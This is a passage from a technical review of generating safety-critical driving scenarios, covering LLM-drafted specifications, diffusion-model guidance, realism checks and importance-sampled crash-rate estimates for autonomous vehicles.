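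Scenarios can also be generated from crash reports. In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026), a language model turns the reports into Scenic code, and the simulator produces 2,000 random variations of each crash while keeping its basic geometry. Two independent assessors compared the reconstructions with the original reports, and more than 80% of their ratings were "Match". This is good evidence that the code describes the right crash, but weaker evidence that the distances and speeds are accurate, since a written report may not contain them.

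### Checked specifications compared with loss code

A language model can also write the rules for a learned generator. In CTG++, it writes the code that computes the penalty for guidance. Zeng and colleagues instead have it write a specification in signal temporal logic, and a type checker examines this before any solver runs. The checker rejects errors such as unknown quantities or attacks that already take place in the seed. It returns each error to the language model, which has up to three attempts to repair the draft.

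The checker rejected 111 of 698 first drafts, and 61 of those could not run. The rejected drafts produced 15 valid scenarios after repair and would have produced 3 without it.

Six language models wrote both specifications and loss code from the same descriptions of crash types. These are the numbers of valid scenarios on nuScenes:

| Language model | Attempts with each method | Valid from specifications | Valid from loss code |
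|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42 | 14 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 168 | 32 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 252 | 64 | 39 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 168 | 23 | 26 |
| All | 698 | 152 | 100 |

Specifications succeeded in 22% of attempts and loss code in 14%, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. Before the experiment, Zeng and colleagues planned to compare the methods on the official descriptions of the 12 crash types that all six models attempted. There, specifications led by 4 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 14. The models attempted different numbers of crash types, so the rows can't be used to rank them.

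The compared methods differed in more than the language of the rules. The solver handled the specifications one road user at a time but optimised the loss code for all road users together, and solving both vehicles together had already reduced success in the team's earlier tests. Loss code also improved to 124 valid scenarios when it used the step rule from CTG instead of the team's own.

Most failures came from rules that were formally correct but unsuitable for the scene. Of the 543 invalid attempts whose specifications reached the solver, 408 included a road rule that the solver couldn't satisfy. Typically, the draft required a crossing or turning attacker to stay on the same road as the vehicle under test from the start. An engineer reading such a rule can see the mistake, but a type checker accepts it.

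One draft is also not enough to judge a description. In 75 pairs of drafts for the same description and scene, at least one draft was valid, but in 52 of those pairs the other failed.

### Coverage of known crash types

Readable specifications let a tester compare the generated set with an existing list of crashes. Zeng and colleagues used the 37 pre-crash types that NHTSA published in 2007. Of these, 23 involve another road user and suit trajectory generation. The public recordings and maps were enough to represent 16 of them, and the language model's specifications led to valid scenarios for 11. Those 11 types account for 46.9% of the crashes in NHTSA's statistics, which are now about two decades old.

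A type counts as covered even if only one attempt succeeded. Across all 16 types, 38 of 304 attempts were valid, or 12.5%. These are some of the results:

| Pre-crash type | Share of crashes | Valid attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead has stopped | 16.4% | 4 of 16 |
| Turning at a junction without signals | 7.3% | 4 of 24 |
| Vehicle ahead slows down | 7.2% | 1 of 16 |
| Changing lanes in the same direction | 5.7% | 9 of 16 |
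| Crossing paths at a junction without signals | 4.4% | 0 of 24 |
| Pedestrian crash, vehicle going straight | 0.7% | 4 of 16 |

The results for four of the 11 types come from a single valid attempt each, and those for most types come from one starting scene. The third row stands out because the team's hand-written specification for lead-vehicle braking produced 73 valid scenarios from 100 nuScenes cases. Those cases were chosen to contain a suitable vehicle ahead, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that a tester should have an expert write the specifications for common crash types and use a language model to draft the others.

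Coverage of the test catalogues is similarly incomplete. Zeng and colleagues generated four of the seven car-to-car emergency-braking scenarios in the 2023 protocols of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. For two others, a straight crossing and an oncoming car that drifts into the lane, 24 attempts each produced no valid scenario. The recordings contained no usable seed for the seventh, in which the vehicle under test turns across the path of an oncoming car.

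## Checking realism and estimating failure rates after rules are imposed

A safety rule changes which scenarios a generator produces and how often it produces each kind. Testers want some of these changes, such as more cut-ins or fewer cars on the pavement. The others are side effects, which can make the traffic unrealistic and the share of failed tests a poor guide to how often the vehicle would fail on the road.

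### The distribution a rule asks for

Let $p(x)$ be the probability density that the unmodified generator gives to scenario $x$. The ideal result of a hard rule is to remove the scenarios that break it and leave the relative frequencies of the others alone:

$$p_{\text{hard}}(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}_\Omega(x)}{P(\Omega)}.$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of scenarios that obey the rule, $\mathbf{1}_\Omega$ is 1 for those scenarios and 0 for all others, and $P(\Omega)$ is the generator's pass rate. A soft rule instead makes scenarios less likely as their penalty $J$ rises:

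$$p_{\text{soft}}(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{-J(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is a good reason for the exponential. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, show that among all distributions with a given average danger score, one of this form stays closest to the original. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

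Suppose a tester wants cut-ins, preferably close ones:

| Kind of scenario | Generator | Penalty $J$ | Hard rule "must contain a cut-in" | Soft rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-in | 90% | 3 | 0% | 51% |
| Mild cut-in | 9% | 1 | 90% | 38% |
| Close cut-in | 1% | 0 | 10% | 11% |

The hard rule keeps the generator's ratio of nine mild cut-ins for every close one. The soft rule changes the ratio to about three to one, and half of its scenarios still contain no cut-in.

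If the penalty is zero for every permitted scenario and positive for the rest, raising its weight moves the soft target towards the hard one. MBM, the predecessor of MBM++, uses this property. Liang and colleagues explain that MBM's penalty weight grows without limit as the noise approaches zero, so in theory the finished samples follow the hard target. Rejection matches that target exactly, if the tester can generate the extra samples it requires.

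### Why guidance and projection miss the target

*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) gives the push that would reach the soft target. At each noise level, the sampler would average $e^{-J}$ over all the finished scenarios that the noisy scenario could still become, then follow the gradient of the logarithm of that average. This usually takes too much computation, so ordinary guidance scores a single estimate of the finished scenario.

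Suppose a noisy sample could end up with a gap of 4 metres or 20 metres, each equally likely. The single estimate is the average, 12 metres, which matches neither outcome. With the earlier penalty of $0.05\,(\text{gap}-10)^2$ for gaps above 10 metres, guidance based on this estimate uses a penalty of 0.2. Averaging $e^{-J}$ over both outcomes instead gives about 0.50, which corresponds to a penalty of 0.69. A hard rule is even more difficult to use for guidance, because a score that is either 0 or 1 has no useful gradient.

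A trained classifier can, in principle, avoid both problems. In *Don't be so negative! Score-based Generative Modeling with Oracle-assisted Guidance*, Naderiparizi, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2023) generate samples with a diffusion model and use a program to label each one as permitted or not. They then train a classifier to estimate, from a noisy sample, the chance that the finished sample will be permitted. They prove that if this classifier were perfect, guiding the model with it would reach the hard target exactly.

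The proof holds only if the classifier's training data contains the same share of bad samples as the model's output. Because a good model produces few bad samples, a developer may instead train on equal numbers of good and bad ones, which distorts the classifier's estimates. Suppose 5% of the model's samples break the rule. At a noisy point near the boundary, where 80% of the outcomes would be permitted, a classifier trained on equal numbers estimates only 17%. Well inside the boundary, where the true share is 99.9%, it estimates 98%. The total push between these two points, measured by the change in the logarithm of the estimate, is almost eight times too strong.

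Naderiparizi and colleagues saw the effect in a test with points on a checkerboard. Guidance with the wrong proportions left only 0.03% of samples outside the permitted squares, but it also pushed samples inwards, leaving too few near the edges. In a safety test, this could remove the scenarios that only just satisfy a limit, which are often the most informative. Keeping equal numbers in the two groups but weighting them by their true shares during training corrects the problem.

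They also tried the method on traffic scenes, where the model places stationary rectangles for vehicles on a map:

| Method | Scenes that break a rule | Likelihood score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 29.3% | −27.5 |
| Classifier with true shares | 17.2% | −27.7 |
| Classifier with equal shares | 15.2% | −28.0 |

The last row fits real traffic worst, but a tester who looked only at violations would choose it. Repeating the procedure with the true shares and merging the result into a single network reduced violations to 5.6%, with a score of −27.0.

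Projection distorts the distribution in the opposite direction, because scenarios pile up at the limit. If generated gaps are spread evenly from 0 to 20 metres and the maximum allowed is 10, clipping the larger gaps to 10 metres puts 55% of all gaps between 9 and 10 metres, compared with the ideal 10%.

### Realism checks and what they overlook

The realism error mentioned earlier, which compares simulated and recorded accelerations and jerks, detects traffic that is jerky overall. It is much less sensitive to one implausible attacker, because it usually pools all vehicles and moments. An 8-second scene with ten vehicles contains 80 vehicle-seconds. If the attacker brakes at 12 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² for one second, the Wasserstein distance between the acceleration distributions changes by at most 0.1 m/s².

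The measure also doesn't capture which car reacted to which. Swapping the accelerations of two cars wouldn't change it, even though one car might then brake for no reason while the other drove into a queue.

An overall distance can also hide large errors in rare behaviour. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the mean and spread of a car's next acceleration. They then compared a bell curve with a heavier-tailed curve for the random part. The bell curve's KL divergence from the data was about twice that of the heavy-tailed curve (0.423 compared with 0.198). But accelerations more than five standard deviations from the predicted mean were, on average, about 71,000 times as common in the data as the bell curve predicted, and 0.88 times as common as the heavy-tailed curve predicted.

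Part of the bell curve's error may come from the networks underestimating the spread. If the comparison used a standard bell curve, a ratio of 71,000 means about 4.1% of the deviations exceeded five standard deviations. If the spread were estimated correctly, that share couldn't exceed 4% for any distribution.

Displacement measures how far a scenario has moved from its seed. It suits methods that make small edits, such as the one by Zeng and colleagues, but a motion with a small displacement can still be impossible. If a car jumps a metre sideways for a tenth of a second and then jumps back, its average displacement over 8 seconds is about a centimetre. Realistic driving can also produce a large displacement. A car that sets off one second late and then drives normally at 15 m/s stays 15 metres behind its seed.

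Another check is to measure the distance from each generated state to the nearest state in the training data and report the largest. This can reveal a single strange position that an average would hide, but not the disappearance of a whole type of behaviour. In the bouncing-balls test of Liang and colleagues, this distance improved slightly, from 0.289 to 0.277, when they added guidance to the diffusion model, but the likelihood score became much worse.

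Likelihood helps detect that kind of damage. Removing only forbidden scenarios leaves more probability for the permitted ones. If 29.3% of a model's samples break the rule, the density of every permitted scenario should rise by a factor of 1.41. A lower likelihood for recordings that obey the rule therefore suggests that the method has also distorted permitted traffic. But this score averages over recordings of mostly ordinary driving, so it shows little about the attack. The likelihood of the attack itself is hard to interpret, because rare and impossible manoeuvres both score low.

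An attack should be unusual, so a generator could do well on all these measures of closeness to ordinary driving by leaving it out. It makes more sense to compare the background traffic with ordinary traffic, and the attacker with recorded examples of the same manoeuvre. Where recordings contain too few examples, crash records can help. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes a simulator that retrieves real crashes similar to the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. The simulator divides a crash into four stages: forming an intention, becoming aware of the risk, responding to the emergency and colliding.

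When the required event isn't too rare, a tester can use rejection sampling to build a small reference set and compare the guided samples with it. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a similar comparison for a model that generates sensor errors instead of traffic. Up to 21.34% of the model's samples caused a collision. The samples had a coverage score of 0.80 when compared with failures found by plain random simulation, but the model missed a few rare failures with unusual sideways movement.

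### From the failure rate in the test to the rate on the road

Even realistic scenarios give a misleading failure rate if dangerous ones are more common in the test set than in real traffic. Suppose dangerous scenes make up 0.1% of real traffic and 50% of the test set, and that the vehicle fails in 20% of the dangerous scenes and never in the others. Its failure rate on the test set is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, but its rate in real traffic is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.02%, which is 500 times lower.

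Importance weights correct for this. Each scenario counts in proportion to how much more or less common it is in real traffic than in the test:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,f(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Here $f$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, $p$ is now the distribution of real traffic, and $q$ is the distribution of the test set.

| Kind of scene | Real traffic | Test set | Weight |
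|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 |
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 |

In 10,000 tests, the vehicle fails about 1,000 times, always in a dangerous scene. The estimated failure rate is 1,000 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.02%, with a typical error of about 3% of its value. Reaching the same precision with ordinary traffic would take about 5.6 million scenarios.

The tester has to know the probabilities under both distributions. If dangerous scenes actually make up 0.2% of traffic, the true rate is twice the estimate, and running more tests won't reveal the mistake. Ding and colleagues distinguish sampling error, which more simulation reduces, from modelling error, which only a better model of traffic reduces.

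The test set must also include every kind of scene in which the vehicle might fail. Suppose it also fails in 1 in 1,000 ordinary scenes, which would raise the real failure rate to 0.12%. A test set made only of dangerous scenes would miss these failures. The mixed set would contain about five of them, and their large weights would make them contribute more to the estimate than the 1,000 failures in dangerous scenes.

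Learned generators can leave such gaps without any warning. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a model of failures at a four-way intersection. Collisions with cars from the north dominated the training data, and the model missed failures involving cars from the other roads. The remedy was to train a separate model for each scenario.

The weights in the example are also valid only if the dangerous scenes in the test resemble those on the road. If guidance makes the attacks harsher, the vehicle might fail in 20% of generated dangerous scenes but only 5% of real ones. The corrected rate would then be four times too high. Fixing this requires separate weights for mild and severe dangerous scenes, and so probabilities for much finer categories.

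### Why diffusion samples are harder to weight

These conditions are manageable when a few named parameters describe the scenario. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cut-in by two numbers, the distance and the speed difference at the start. *Part II* (2026) fits a distribution of these numbers to 11,701 recorded cut-ins. The paper uses this distribution to choose test cases, but the distribution could also supply $p(x)$. The tester chooses $q(x)$, so it is known exactly, and a plot of the two numbers shows which combinations the test has missed.

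A diffusion model doesn't directly provide a scenario's probability. Calculating it would require adding up all the noise paths that could lead to that scenario, so developers often settle for a lower bound on the probability's natural logarithm. If that bound is off by 5, the scenario's weight in the failure-rate estimate is off by a factor of almost 150. Autoregressive models do provide a probability for each step, but small errors compound when these probabilities are multiplied. Ten vehicles over 50 steps give 500 factors, and if each is 1% too high, their product is about 145 times too high.

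Weights proportional to $e^{J(x)}$ can be computed without the densities, but they would give a wrong failure rate because guidance does not reach the soft target exactly.

Subedi and colleagues solve part of the problem with a method called DireSMC, which calculates the weight while the sample is being made. Because guidance shifts only the mean of each denoising step, the ratio between the step's unguided and guided probabilities is easy to compute from numbers the sampler already has. In the notation used earlier for guidance, a step with gradient $g_k$, noise size $\sigma_k$ and random draw $z_k$ multiplies the weight by

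$$\exp\left(\sigma_k\, g_k\cdot z_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_k^2\lVert g_k\rVert^2\right).$$

In the earlier example with a gradient of 0.6 and a noise size of 2 metres, a draw of zero gives a factor of 0.49. The product of these factors over all steps corrects for the guidance. Poor guidance makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. DireSMC also discards samples with very small weights along the way, copies those with large weights, and then varies the copies.

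DireSMC estimated the probability of combined heat and drought in a climate model 9 to 1,413 times more efficiently than plain sampling, for events with probabilities from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$. Subedi and colleagues didn't test it on traffic. A traffic version would have to carry the weights through every new plan as the vehicle under test reacts. An 8-second scene with a new plan every half second would need 16 rounds of denoising. The result would also be the probability under the generator, so it would be too low if the generator produced too few reckless drivers.

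This correction doesn't work for projection. When clipping moves half the samples to a gap of exactly 10 metres, those samples have no usable weight, because the original generator has practically no chance of producing that value.

### Crash rates from learned traffic models

Importance sampling for driving scenarios is older than diffusion models. Ding and colleagues describe early versions that represented scenarios as Bayesian networks or factor graphs, in which the probabilities are explicit. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained the background vehicles only on safety-critical moments, which avoids most of the uninformative data that Liu and Feng had described. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic.

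A tester can also simulate ordinary traffic and count the crashes, if the model reproduces rare behaviour accurately. Chen and colleagues did this for human-driven vehicles, using each of their two curves. With the bell curve, the simulation produced no crashes in 35.3 million miles, although real drivers would have had about 70. With the heavy-tailed curve, it produced 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with about 2 in reality. Unlike NeuralNDE, the heavy-tailed simulation needed no later correction to match a crash rate.

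That match is less precise than it looks. If Chen and colleagues used the same statistical test for both curves, their published result implies that the second simulation covered only about 1.3 million miles and contained about four crashes. Four crashes in that distance would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.9 to 8 crashes per million miles.

Liu and colleagues combine realistic traffic with importance sampling to measure the crash rate of a complete driving system. In their simulator, each driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They adjust these chances until the types of crash match local records. With human drivers only, the simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. This close match, like NeuralNDE's, is mainly a result of the calibration.

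To speed up the test, the program looks for the background vehicle most likely to cause a crash, called the critical vehicle. For each manoeuvre that vehicle could make, it multiplies the manoeuvre's natural probability by the chance that it would lead to a collision. It then makes the vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely and leaves the other vehicles' probabilities unchanged. Suppose a driver would naturally cut in once in 10,000 times in that situation, and the program raises this to once in 10. The program multiplies the run's weight by 0.001 if the driver cuts in and by 1.11 otherwise. Other vehicles and moments without a critical vehicle contribute a factor of exactly 1, which leaves far fewer factors in the product that could be wrong.

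In Part II, the team tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 simulated laps of the Mcity test site in Michigan. It crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The test also exposed a fault at a small roundabout, where a merging car could make the system replan its path and then get stuck. The developers fixed the fault after receiving the report.

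The crash rate was about one every 330 miles, so plain simulation would also have measured it fairly quickly. Collecting 100 crashes would take about 33,000 miles, compared with 33 million miles for a vehicle as safe as a human driver. The Autoware result therefore doesn't show how well the method works for a very safe vehicle, where it would save the most time.

A safer vehicle may also fail in different situations. The program estimates the chance of a collision by using a model of human driving in place of the vehicle under test. It may therefore not oversample situations that humans handle easily but the vehicle doesn't. Failures in those situations still count, but they appear only at their natural rate, so a few of them can dominate the estimate.

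The measured rate applies to Autoware's decisions, because Liu and colleagues bypassed its perception software and gave it the true positions of all road users. The rate also includes crashes in which another driver was at fault. In several of these, Autoware had the right of way in a roundabout and didn't slow for a car that was merging aggressively. To estimate the rate of preventable crashes, a tester has to check whether each crash was avoidable and add up the weights of only those that were.
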